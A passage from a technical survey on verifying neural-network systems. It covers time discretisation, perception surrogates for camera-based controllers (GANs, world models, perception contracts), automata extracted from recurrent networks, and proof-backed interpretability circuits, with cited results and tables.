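A model that advances in time steps can also miss events between them. At 20 m/s and ten checks a second, a car moves 2 metres between checks. If the model tests only the positions at 0, 2, 4 metres and so on, it misses a barrier 10 centimetres thick at 3 metres. A verifier can then prove that the car never touches the barrier, even though the car's path runs through it.

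Bak and Tran checked for near collisions once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close by 2,400 feet between checks, and the near-collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so their proof for fast aircraft could miss a near collision that occurs between checks. The near collisions they found are unaffected, because each occurs at a checked moment. In HorizontalCAS, aircraft close by at most 385 feet per second, and no moment is more than half a second from a check, so the true separation is at most about 193 feet less than at the nearest check. That difference is small compared with the 1,046-foot separation that Julian and Kochenderfer proved.

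By the same reasoning, a simple remedy is to enlarge the unsafe zone by the distance covered in half a time step. This adds a metre on each side of the barrier for the car, but it adds 1,200 feet to a 500-foot radius for the fastest aircraft, so many harmless encounters would count as unsafe.

A more precise remedy is to enclose the whole path between checks. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, designed such an analysis for the ACAS Xu networks, with one fixed pair of speeds and an intruder flying straight. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) applies the same principle by bounding the controller's output at each check, holding that output constant until the next one, and enclosing all the motion in between. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates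 for Interconnected Systems* (2026) keeps the simple step equation but calculates how far it can deviate from the continuous motion, and makes the safety conditions stricter by that amount.

A model must also specify how often the controller acts. A controller that acts more often is harder to verify, although engineers usually expect it to perform better. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, showed this difficulty for a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, with a second network standing in for the camera. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and counted those from which it provably stays on the runway. The share was 90% with one action per second, 76% with ten and zero with a hundred. Each step slightly loosens the enclosure of the aircraft's possible states, and a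 faster controller needs more steps to cover the same time.

To solve this, they modelled a controller that acts continuously. Around each cell, they replaced the network with a linear formula plus an error band, so that a standard tool for differential equations could enclose the motion. This raised the share to 84%.

The 84% depends on the network staying inside the error bands, and someone has to prove that it does. Two leading verifiers failed to settle this for about 80% of the cells, even though one of them had up to 12 hours per query. Among the rest, a few bands were too narrow by about 5%. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then widened the bands by 10%, which left 83% of the cells safe, but most of the checks remained unresolved, so the safety proof is incomplete. Real controllers also don't act continuously, and their timing fluctuates slightly.

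In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a control envelope, a rule specifying which actions are safe in each state. The envelope has already been proved safe for continuous motion over unlimited time, so a verifier has to prove that the network always chooses an action the envelope allows, rather than follow the system step by step. Suppose a car is closing on the one in front at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10 metres to match the other car's speed. If the controller might not act again for half a second, coasting uses up another 5 metres, so the envelope allows coasting only when the gap is more than 15 metres.

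The envelope turns safety back into a property of the network alone, though one derived from the physics. The approach also works with irregular timing, as long as the controller acts at least as often as the envelope assumes. However, someone must first find an envelope and prove it correct. Its conditions usually involve squares and products that ordinary network verifiers can't handle, so Teuber and colleagues had to develop a new method. In a vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapped the unsafe states in others.

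Control engineers also use a third kind of proof, based on finding a quantity that shrinks along every possible motion, like the energy of a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to use a network verifier to check that the quantity shrinks. In practice, the continuous-time check leaves out a small area around the target.

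### Choosing what the model allows

None of these methods establishes how much the brakes can vary, how late a pilot can respond or what the other aircraft may do, and small changes in such assumptions can change the outcome. The braking car from the start of this section stopped with 2.4 metres to spare. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, it travels another 2 metres and violates the two-metre requirement. If the obstacle is a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s, the pedestrian covers more than 4 metres before the car would have stopped, and the two collide.

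Limits on a disturbance are particularly hard to choose when the only evidence is a probability distribution. Katz and colleagues explain that the designers of ACAS X assumed random accelerations for the intruder, drawn from a normal distribution, and a random delay for the pilot. A normal distribution has no largest value, so a worst-case proof needs a cutoff. Suppose the acceleration has a 99.7% chance of staying within the chosen limit in each second. If the seconds are independent, it still exceeds the limit at least once in about 15% of one-minute encounters. The proof wouldn't cover those encounters, though most would end safely.

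People can also act in ways that the model leaves out. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the advice from TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. TCAS predicts the effect of its advice by assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates steadily in the advised direction. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS's poor handling of behaviour outside such assumptions contributed to the accident.

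A looser model covers more of what people and machines really do, but it also produces more false alarms. Some arise in the analysis and take up engineers' time, while others arise in the cockpit. Julian and Kochenderfer got HorizontalCAS to tolerate variable turn rates by retraining it to alert more readily, but pilots who receive too many unnecessary alerts stop trusting the system. Reducing such alerts was one reason for developing ACAS X.

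No single limit is obviously right, so it helps to widen the limit until the proof fails and report the value at which that happens, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for the pilot's acceleration. For the braking car, the two-metre guarantee holds until the actual braking can differ from the commanded braking by about 1.1 m/s². Engineers can take measurements on a wet road to check whether the difference stays below that value.

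## Modelling what the sensors deliver

In the braking example so far, the controller knew the exact gap to the obstacle. A real system has to estimate the gap from a camera image, usually with a neural network, and the estimate can be wrong. With the weakest brakes the model allows, the car needs 29.6 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the controller starts braking when the network estimates the gap at 32 metres but the actual gap is 29, the car hits the obstacle, even though its brakes and motion match the model.

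A closed-loop proof therefore needs a model of the camera too, because reachability analysis bounds the controller's commands over a set of states, whereas this controller takes images as input. Let I(s) be the set of images that the real camera could deliver in state s. Nobody has a formula for I(s), because the image depends not only on the gap but also on the obstacle's colour, the weather and everything else in view.

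A perception surrogate replaces I(s) with a set M(s) that a verifier can handle. By the containment rule from earlier, a safety proof carries over to the real camera if M(s) contains I(s) for every state s that the car can reach. A weaker condition is also enough because the images affect the car only through the controller's commands. Under this condition, every command that an image in I(s) can trigger is also triggered by some image in M(s). Both conditions refer to I(s), so they can only be supported with evidence from real images.

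### A network that draws the runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced a camera with a neural network that draws the picture. Their example is a small aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway in a flight simulator. A network reads images from a camera on the wing and estimates p, the distance from the centre line in metres, and θ, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ, so an aircraft that drifts to one side steers back. The proof took five steps:

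1. The researchers recorded 10,000 simulator images, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centre line and up to 30° off course. They shrank each one to the 8 × 16 grey pixels that the controller reads.
2. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on these images. A GAN consists of a generator, which draws images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. This generator takes p, θ and two latent numbers. Nobody assigns the latent numbers a meaning, but they can account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
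3. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The joined network turns four numbers into a steering angle, so nobody has to describe a set of images with 128 pixels.
4. They cut the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For every cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angle over all positions, headings and latent numbers.
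5. From these angles they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. They then worked backwards from the cells more than 10 metres from the centre line, which are off the runway. A cell is safe if no sequence of steps from it leads off the runway.

The proof succeeded for most cells, including every position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. It failed for cells where the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, probably because there is no time to turn back. Katz and colleagues also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, at most 10° off course, gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

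These results hold for every image that the generator can draw, but its training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work, so the theorem doesn't cover those conditions.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes reducing the camera picture from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 as one of the simplifications that made verification practical. The controller itself reads the small image, so the reduction is not an error, but a controller that reads the full picture would need a new proof.

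The first generator was also unsuitable for most verifiers, so the researchers tried two ways of training a simpler network to replace it. One version seemed to draw only the views between the dashes of the centre line, and they rejected it. A proof based on that version would have left out every view with a dash, and a verifier would not have detected the omission. They used the other version, which had learned to imitate the first generator's images.

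During training, each latent number ranged from −1 to 1. The first verification results showed that values near the ends often produced images with unrealistic artefacts, so the researchers cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removes 36% of the possible pairs of latent numbers. Discarding images that no camera would take is reasonable, much like dismissing a spurious counterexample. But the proof now also depends on the remaining pairs producing any realistic images that the discarded pairs could produce.

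### Why similar pixels are weak evidence

To check the generator, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator can produce for the same position and heading. Their recall measure is the share of training images whose closest generated image is within a chosen distance. By this measure, the imitating generator was clearly better than the one that missed the dashes, and narrowing the latent range made little difference.

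Recall is useful for comparing generators, but it doesn't establish that the generated set contains every real image. As with the fog and snow generators discussed earlier, real images lie outside the set, so the proof would need a margin around it, which the researchers left to future work. They also measured recall on the training images, and new images could lie further from the set.

The distance is also a problem because very different changes to an image can have the same value. A distance of 1 can mean that one pixel has changed from white to black, or that all 128 pixels have changed by about 0.09. A controller that steers by a thin painted line might react strongly to the first change and ignore the second, or the other way round.

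Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that an image generator with more accurate pixels can cause larger errors in a controller's commands. For one test, MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to climb a hill, they trained two generators with almost the same pixel accuracy. Their mean squared errors were 0.0023 and 0.0029. On a scale from −1 to 1, the controller's commands for generated images differed from its commands for the real ones by an average of 0.248 with the first generator and 0.018 with the second.

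The second generator did better because its training also penalised differences in the commands. When Geng and colleagues made this penalty very large, the pictures became much less accurate while the commands barely changed. As they note, such a generator fits the controller rather than the camera, so a team that retrains its controller would have to check the generator again. Comparing commands is still better than comparing pixels, since the car responds only to commands. But a small average difference on test images doesn't rule out a large difference on another image.

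### Latent numbers with a physical meaning

Cai and colleagues applied the GAN method to emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary one from up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 m/s, and the controller acts on a 32 × 32 image 20 times a second. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

Following the car one step at a time did not prove any cell safe, even when the car was far from the obstacle and almost stationary. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, a fortieth of the length of a cell, but the method rounds outwards to whole cells. It therefore counts the next cell as reachable, then the one after that, until the modelled car hits the obstacle. Treating three steps as one large network reduced this error. Cai and colleagues then proved 2,669 cells safe and simulated collisions starting from 3,463 others, which left 3,868 undecided.

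The proofs let each of the generator's four latent numbers vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. The paper's appendix lists these numbers as draws from a standard normal distribution, so all four would fall in that range about four times in a billion. The proofs therefore probably cover little more than one image for each distance. No one can say what the range means on a road, because the latent numbers don't correspond to anything in particular. Cai and colleagues say that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world.

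In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tie the latent numbers to physical conditions instead. Their world model is a network that generates an image from the car's state and one or more such conditions. For colour images of the braking scene, the condition is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. The researchers trained the network to reproduce images from 240 simulated drives with different sun heights. The sun height can only rescale and shift whole layers of the picture, so the state mainly determines where things are and the sun determines how they look.

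This lets people understand and question the range. An engineer can see that the proof covers any height of the sun but not rain, because no latent number represents rain. The model also allows the sun to change height twenty times a second. This is an over-approximation, so a safety proof still covers a steady sun.

Akinwande and colleagues compared the drawn images with simulator images they had kept out of training. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares local patterns and is 1 for identical images.

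| Scene | Surrogate | Typical pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Simplified generator from Katz and colleagues | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN from Cai and colleagues | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN from Cai and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 0.118 | 0.823 |

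The world models did better in every case, and most were much smaller than the GANs. The colour comparison somewhat favoured the world model, because it received the true height of the sun for each image while the GAN used a fixed latent value. In the taxiing comparison, the older generator had an advantage because it had been trained on the test images.

The remaining errors are large. An error of 0.118 is about 30 of the 255 brightness steps in an image file, but the robustness proofs described earlier for small colour photographs cover changes of 2 or 8 steps. Such proofs could not cover the difference between a drawn image and a simulated one.

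The same paper also presents a stronger verification procedure, which combines simulation with forward and backward reachability. The results for the 10,000 braking cells are:

| Verification by | Images and surrogate | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Grey, GAN | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Grey, same GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
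| Akinwande and colleagues | Colour, world model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

A falsified cell contains at least one start from which the modelled car crashes. Most of these crashes reveal little about the network or the camera. Full braking in this model decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so a car travelling at 30 m/s needs almost 57 metres to stop. No controller could stop the car in time from nearly a third of the starts considered.

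The two grey results use the same system and the same GAN, so the improvement between them comes from the verification procedure and is not evidence in favour of world models, which neither result used. The colour result can't be compared with them in this way because the images, the surrogate and the network that estimates the distance all differ. Akinwande and colleagues had also not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. The lower number of verified cells is therefore not evidence that the world model is harder to verify or that the colour system is less safe.

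The need for a proof also influenced the choice of network. The original colour system estimates distance with an attention network, a type that verifiers handle poorly. Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network instead. In a separate test, with 10 hours of graphics-processor time per network, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the convolutional network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

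The main limitation, acknowledged in the paper, is that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera it replaces. The images came from a driving simulator, so a team relying on the proof would have to show that the world model matches the simulator and that the simulator matches real roads.

### Other ways to model a camera

Researchers have also developed surrogates that avoid the GAN's unexplained latent numbers, and some don't produce images at all.

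| Model | What has to be true | How it could fail in the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric camera model | The formulas describe everything that affects the picture | Low sun causes glare that hides the car ahead |
| Perception contract | The error in the estimated distance stays within a stated bound | Engineers measured the error in dry weather, and it grows in fog |
| Confusion-matrix model | Errors are as frequent as in the test images, and each one is independent of the last | An unusual trailer fools the network in every frame |
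| Deterministic world model | One picture per state is enough to predict the controller's commands | The model draws the road at noon, and the car drives at dusk |

Geometric models calculate the image from the laws of perspective. In an ideal camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f × X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is a constant of the camera. If f is 800 and a runway light is 20 metres to the side and between 390 and 410 metres ahead, the light appears between 39.0 and 41.1 pixels from the centre. This range follows from optics and requires no training images. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses camera geometry to verify a network that lands an aircraft.

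*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) extends the approach to scenes whose parts move separately, such as a robot arm with two links. The first link rotates about a fixed point. The second rotates about the end of the first, so its picture has to shift as well as turn. The method bounds the pixels of each part and then combines the bounds, taking into account which part is in front. The combined bounds contain every picture that the formulas allow, so a safety proof is sound for the modelled scene.

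They tested this on three simple simulated exercises, and they say that real-world use would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality. The method works only if someone can divide the scene into known objects. A street contains too many kinds of object for this to be practical. A runway is a better candidate, though snow on the markings would still invalidate the formulas.

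Perception contracts describe the estimates that the network may produce, without modelling the image. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract by two conditions. First, the contract must allow every estimate that the real perception system can produce in at least part of the environment. Second, the car must stay within a chosen set of safe states when the contract replaces that system in the closed loop.

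For the car travelling at 20 m/s, a contract might require that the estimated gap never exceed the true gap by more than 1 metre. To stop two metres short of the obstacle, the car must start braking with at least 31.6 metres left, and it travels 2 metres between readings. The car is therefore safe if the controller brakes as soon as the estimate is 34.6 metres or less. At the previous reading, the estimate was above 34.6 metres, so the true gap was above 33.6 metres, and one reading later it is still above 31.6. The calculation does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels.

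The hard part is justifying the bound of 1 metre. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) describes one method, which takes the largest error on the training data and adds a buffer for the states in between. Suppose engineers have measured the error at every metre of distance and never found more than 0.4 metres. Every point between the measurements is within half a metre of one, so if the error can't change by more than 0.6 metres per metre of distance, it is at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 metres. The engineers still have to justify the 0.6, and the buffer doesn't cover a change in the weather. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) presents an earlier version of the idea, for systems whose motion follows known linear equations. It treats the camera and network as a "virtual sensor" with a learned error bound.

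A proof that relies on a contract also can't show how safe the system is if the network sometimes breaks the contract, as Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. This is a serious drawback for networks that are occasionally very wrong.

Probabilistic models account for such errors by using counts of how often they occur. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for taxiing aircraft, using 11,108 test images. They sorted the headings into left, straight and right and built a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the network mistakes one for another. The aircraft was pointing right in 1,972 of the images. The network's output was correct for 1,017 of these, straight for 744 and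 left for 211.

Dividing each count by 1,972 gives probabilities of 0.516, 0.377 and 0.107, which the model uses in place of the camera and the network. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing right. The network has a probability of 0.107 of reading the heading as left and 0.842 of reading the position correctly. If both happen, the controller turns the aircraft further right, which the model counts as exceeding the 35° limit. The probability of this failure in one step is 0.107 × 0.842, or about 9%. A program then combines such probabilities over many steps, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the network.

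The result is now a probability of failure rather than a guarantee for every case, and it depends on several assumptions about the test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions stay the same.

The model also draws the error at each step independently, whereas a real camera takes nearly the same picture several times in a row. If a network misreads 10% of images, the chance of five misreadings in a row is one in 100,000 when errors are independent. If the cause is a shadow that stays in view for all five images, the chance could be closer to one in ten.

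The model also assigns a probability of zero to errors that never occurred in the test. TaxiNet read none of the 2,101 left-pointing images as right, but the true rate of this mistake could still be as high as about 1 in 700 at the 95% confidence level. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but left out errors they had not observed.

A single table can also hide large differences between conditions. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A table built from equal numbers of both would give about 73%, which is too low for bright conditions and far too high for dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore build a table for each condition and calculate a bound on the failure probability that holds whatever order the conditions occur in. This requires a list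 of conditions and representative images for each, and the bound doesn't cover conditions missing from the list.

A deterministic world model has no latent numbers, so it draws exactly one image for each state. Geng and colleagues argue that a GAN's latent numbers harm verification. Because these numbers have no physical meaning, people have to choose wide ranges for them, and the verification covers many images that the camera would never produce. In four tests, removing the latent numbers narrowed the bounds on how safely the system behaves by a factor of 1.9 to 69.

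Narrower bounds are only better if the model still includes the images the real camera can produce. At the same distance, the camera takes different pictures at noon and at dusk, and a deterministic model includes at most one of them. Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the surrogate system and that the model may handle large changes in lighting poorly. They rightly criticize latent variables that have no physical meaning, but a model can avoid these and still include the variation in lighting by using a physical quantity such as the height of the sun.

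Finding a failure, unlike proving that there is none, requires none of these models. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) runs the controller on simulated images and uses reachability analysis to find starting states that lead to an accident. Like the search by Seshia and colleagues in the braking simulator, the method separates dangerous misreadings from harmless ones. An engineer then only has to confirm that the images in one such failure could occur in reality.

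A perception contract is probably the best choice for the braking system, because its main assumption is about distance in metres rather than pixel values. A test crew can park a car 40 metres away in the rain at dusk, measure the gap with a tape and compare it with the network's estimate.

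## Replacing the network with a simpler model or an explanation of it

The network in the braking system may be too large for any verifier. One alternative is to prove the property for something simpler that behaves in nearly the same way, such as a smaller network, a table of states and rules, or a few of the network's own components that seem to produce most of its behavior.

Let f be the network and g its replacement. A proof about g applies to f with an error margin, similar to the earlier allowance for rounding. If |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ 0.1 for every x in the input region and a verifier proves that g(x) ≥ 0.3 there, then f(x) ≥ 0.2 throughout the region.

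If f and g are classifiers and each of f's scores is within δ of g's score for the same class, f's score for g's top class can be up to δ lower than g's, and its score for another class up to δ higher. The two therefore give the same label if g's top score exceeds all its other scores by more than 2δ.

Inferring f ≥ 0.2 from g ≥ 0.3 requires f and g to differ by at most 0.1 everywhere in the region. Suppose g(x) = 0.5 for all x between 0 and 1, and f is identical except for a dip one millionth wide, where it falls to −1. A network can make such a dip with three ReLUs. If someone compares f and g at 10,000 random points, there is a 99% chance that every point misses the dip and the largest observed difference is zero. The conclusion that f ≥ 0.2 would still be false, even though the proof that g ≥ 0.3 is correct.

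Samples can support a claim about probability instead. If the chance of a difference above 0.1 is ε, the probability that none of n independent samples shows one is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 10,000 samples, this is below 5% once ε exceeds about 0.0003. So if the difference is at most 0.1 on every sample, then with 95% confidence f(x) ≥ 0.2 for at least 99.97% of inputs drawn in the same way. For a controller that reads 20 images a second, that still allows an exception about every three minutes.

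To prove the bound for every input, one can feed the same x to the large network f and its surrogate g, and use a verifier to check whether their outputs can ever differ by more than 0.1. The verifier must then analyze f, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. This can still be worthwhile, because one proof of closeness can be reused for every property that people later prove about g. But if the verifier can't handle f at all, a small surrogate usually provides only statistical evidence.

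### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. In the simplest case, it accepts or rejects the sequence after the last symbol. A finite automaton also accepts or rejects sequences, but it has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. Two states are enough, for instance, to track whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s. Automata are useful replacements for the network because standard algorithms can decide exactly whether an automaton accepts any forbidden sequence.

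Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract an automaton with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* relies on two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given sequence, and running the network gives the answer. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all sequences and, if not, for a sequence on which they differ. No practical method answers this exactly for a large network, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer:

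1. They group the network's states into clusters, starting with a single cluster, and treat the clusters as the states of a second automaton.
2. A program explores both automata in parallel until they disagree about a sequence.
3. The program runs the network on that sequence. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* uses the sequence to build a better one.
4. If the clustering is wrong, the program splits a cluster and starts exploring again.
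5. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample is genuine because it has been checked against the network. But as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, two automata that agree with each other can both differ from the network.

The method worked well on networks trained to recognise simple artificial languages. For languages that need ten states, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random sequences 1,000 symbols long. The method did much worse on a network trained to recognise email addresses. That network had scored 100% on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but after three minutes the automaton had 134 states and its accuracy on the training examples was close to random.

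Yet even this poor model helped find errors. The attempt quickly showed that the network accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem" as email addresses.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore check the property on every early automaton, instead of waiting for an accurate one. Let L(R) be the set of sequences the network accepts, L(H) the set the current automaton accepts, and L(A) the set the specification allows. The network is correct if

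L(R) ⊆ L(H) ⊆ L(A).

A standard algorithm checks the second inclusion exactly. If the inclusion fails, the program runs the network on the sequence that violates it, which either exposes an error in the network or helps improve the automaton. If it holds, the program tests the first inclusion on random sequences.

Because this test is random, a successful run gives only a statistical guarantee. With confidence 1 − γ, the probability that a random sequence is both accepted by the network and forbidden by the specification is below ε. This follows because the test bounds the probability of accepted sequences outside L(H), and every forbidden sequence is outside L(A) and therefore outside L(H). Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both ε and γ to 0.0005. The first automaton then requires about 16,600 random sequences, and each later one requires roughly 1,400 more than the one before, because repeated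 tests give a faulty network more chances to pass by luck.

They compared three methods on 138 test problems:

| Method | Problems with an error found | Average time | Average length of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing alone | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 symbols |
| Extract an accurate automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 symbols |
| Check the property during extraction | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 symbols |

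Random testing found the most errors, but its long counterexamples are hard to learn from. For 81 of the 109 errors in the last row, Khmelnitsky and colleagues found a loop in the automaton that they could repeat to produce many more errors. One network wrongly accepted the sequence a, b, c, e, e, and it made the same error when they repeated the first four letters up to 100 times.

The statistical guarantee depends on how the random sequences are drawn. The email network's alphabet has 38 characters, so a string of uniformly random characters ends in ".net" about once in two million tries. A network whose only mistake was accepting every string with that ending would almost certainly pass the test with ε = 0.0005.

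A recurrent network can also be verified without a stand-in. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) look for invariants, conditions that hold at every step of the sequence. They use these to reduce the problem to verifying a network without recurrence, which ordinary verifiers can handle.

### Circuits with a proven error bound

Interpretability researchers study how a network computes its answers, partly by looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that accounts for some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers fix all the other components at constant values, often zero, and check whether the output stays roughly the same. They normally do this for a sample of inputs, so they measure the circuit's error on that sample but don't prove a bound on it.

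Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a bound on the error instead. They join the full network and the circuit at the input, then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to show that the outputs differ by at most δ throughout pixel balls around chosen images. Their program starts with the full network and tries to remove each component in turn, keeping a removal only if the proof still succeeds. They compared the resulting circuits with ones found by the same procedure using sampled inputs:

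| Images | Average circuit size, sampled | Average circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits that stayed within δ throughout the balls | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| MNIST digits | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
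| TaxiNet runway images | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it found violated the bound somewhere in the balls. Adding one to three components was enough to get a provable circuit.

Fixing the other components at zero is a questionable test, because they may never all be zero in normal operation. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, which covers the circuit's output on a finite list of reference images while the other components take any values they reach over a whole region of inputs. Only 38% to 58% of the circuits found by fixing those components at zero met this guarantee.

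Both guarantees have the limits of pixel balls described earlier, so they cover almost none of the images that a camera will take. The networks were small image models of the kind used in the verification competition, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models. Each proof also required analysing the full network, so the method didn't reduce the computation needed for verification. With the proofs, though, a person who studies seven filters knows how far the full network can depart from them within the region.

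### Explanations that shorten a proof

An explanation can also guide a proof about the full network instead of replacing the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained each one to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

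There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists, so a computer can prove the accuracy by running the network on each. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks solve the task. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each number in the list a weight and uses the weights to combine information about the numbers. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The largest number therefore gets most of the weight, and the network copies it to the output.

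A proof can use this structure to cover many lists at once. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that gets certain simple lists right must also get more varied lists right, so it is enough to check lists with at most three different values. Shorter proofs also treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is wrong, the proof is still valid but establishes a lower accuracy.

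Suppose part of a proof needs the smallest value of a(y) + b(y, z), where a(y) = y, b(y, z) = z − y, y runs from 0 to 63 and z is 0 or 1. The sum is just z, so its minimum is 0. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 + (−63) = −63, because it uses y = 0 in one term and y = 63 in the other. Interval arithmetic was loose for the same reason. Someone who understands that b depends mostly on y can move its average over z, which is 0.5 − y, into the first term. The first term is then always 0.5 and the second is z − 0.5, so the separate minima add up to the correct minimum, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

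Gross and colleagues used this regrouping in many of their 102 proof strategies. Four of the strategies show the effect:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check lists with at most three different values | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also treat parts separately, with regrouping | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
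| The same without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column shows how much the researchers think remains to be understood. It counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming that the structure used in the proof is correct. Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained but proved lower accuracies. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

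*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to judge explanations obtained by any method, on the grounds that both the tightness of the bound and the length of the proof are informative. This seems sensible, because a vague or mistaken explanation of a network can't produce a short proof of high accuracy.

Extending the method to large networks will be difficult. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied had only one layer and lacked some standard parts of a transformer. Their attention weights depend on a product of four tables of numbers, and one simple pattern describes this product with a small error. But when the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proven accuracy was too low to be useful. A network with many layers has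 far more places where such errors can build up. The result is also an average over all lists, so even the 95.3% proof allows errors on up to 4.7% of them.

### Whether an explanation is unique

All of these bounds can hold even when other explanations also fit. But people often want to use an explanation to predict what a network will do outside the proven region or after further training, and explanations that fit everything tested so far can give different predictions for new cases.

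In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, a network combines the outputs of six components by XOR (the result is 1 if an odd number of them are 1). The full network always outputs its second input, x₂. One component computes x₂, so it alone is a perfect circuit. Another component computes x₁, and a third computes x₁ XOR x₂. Combining these two also gives x₂, so they form a second perfect circuit, and neither can be removed from it.

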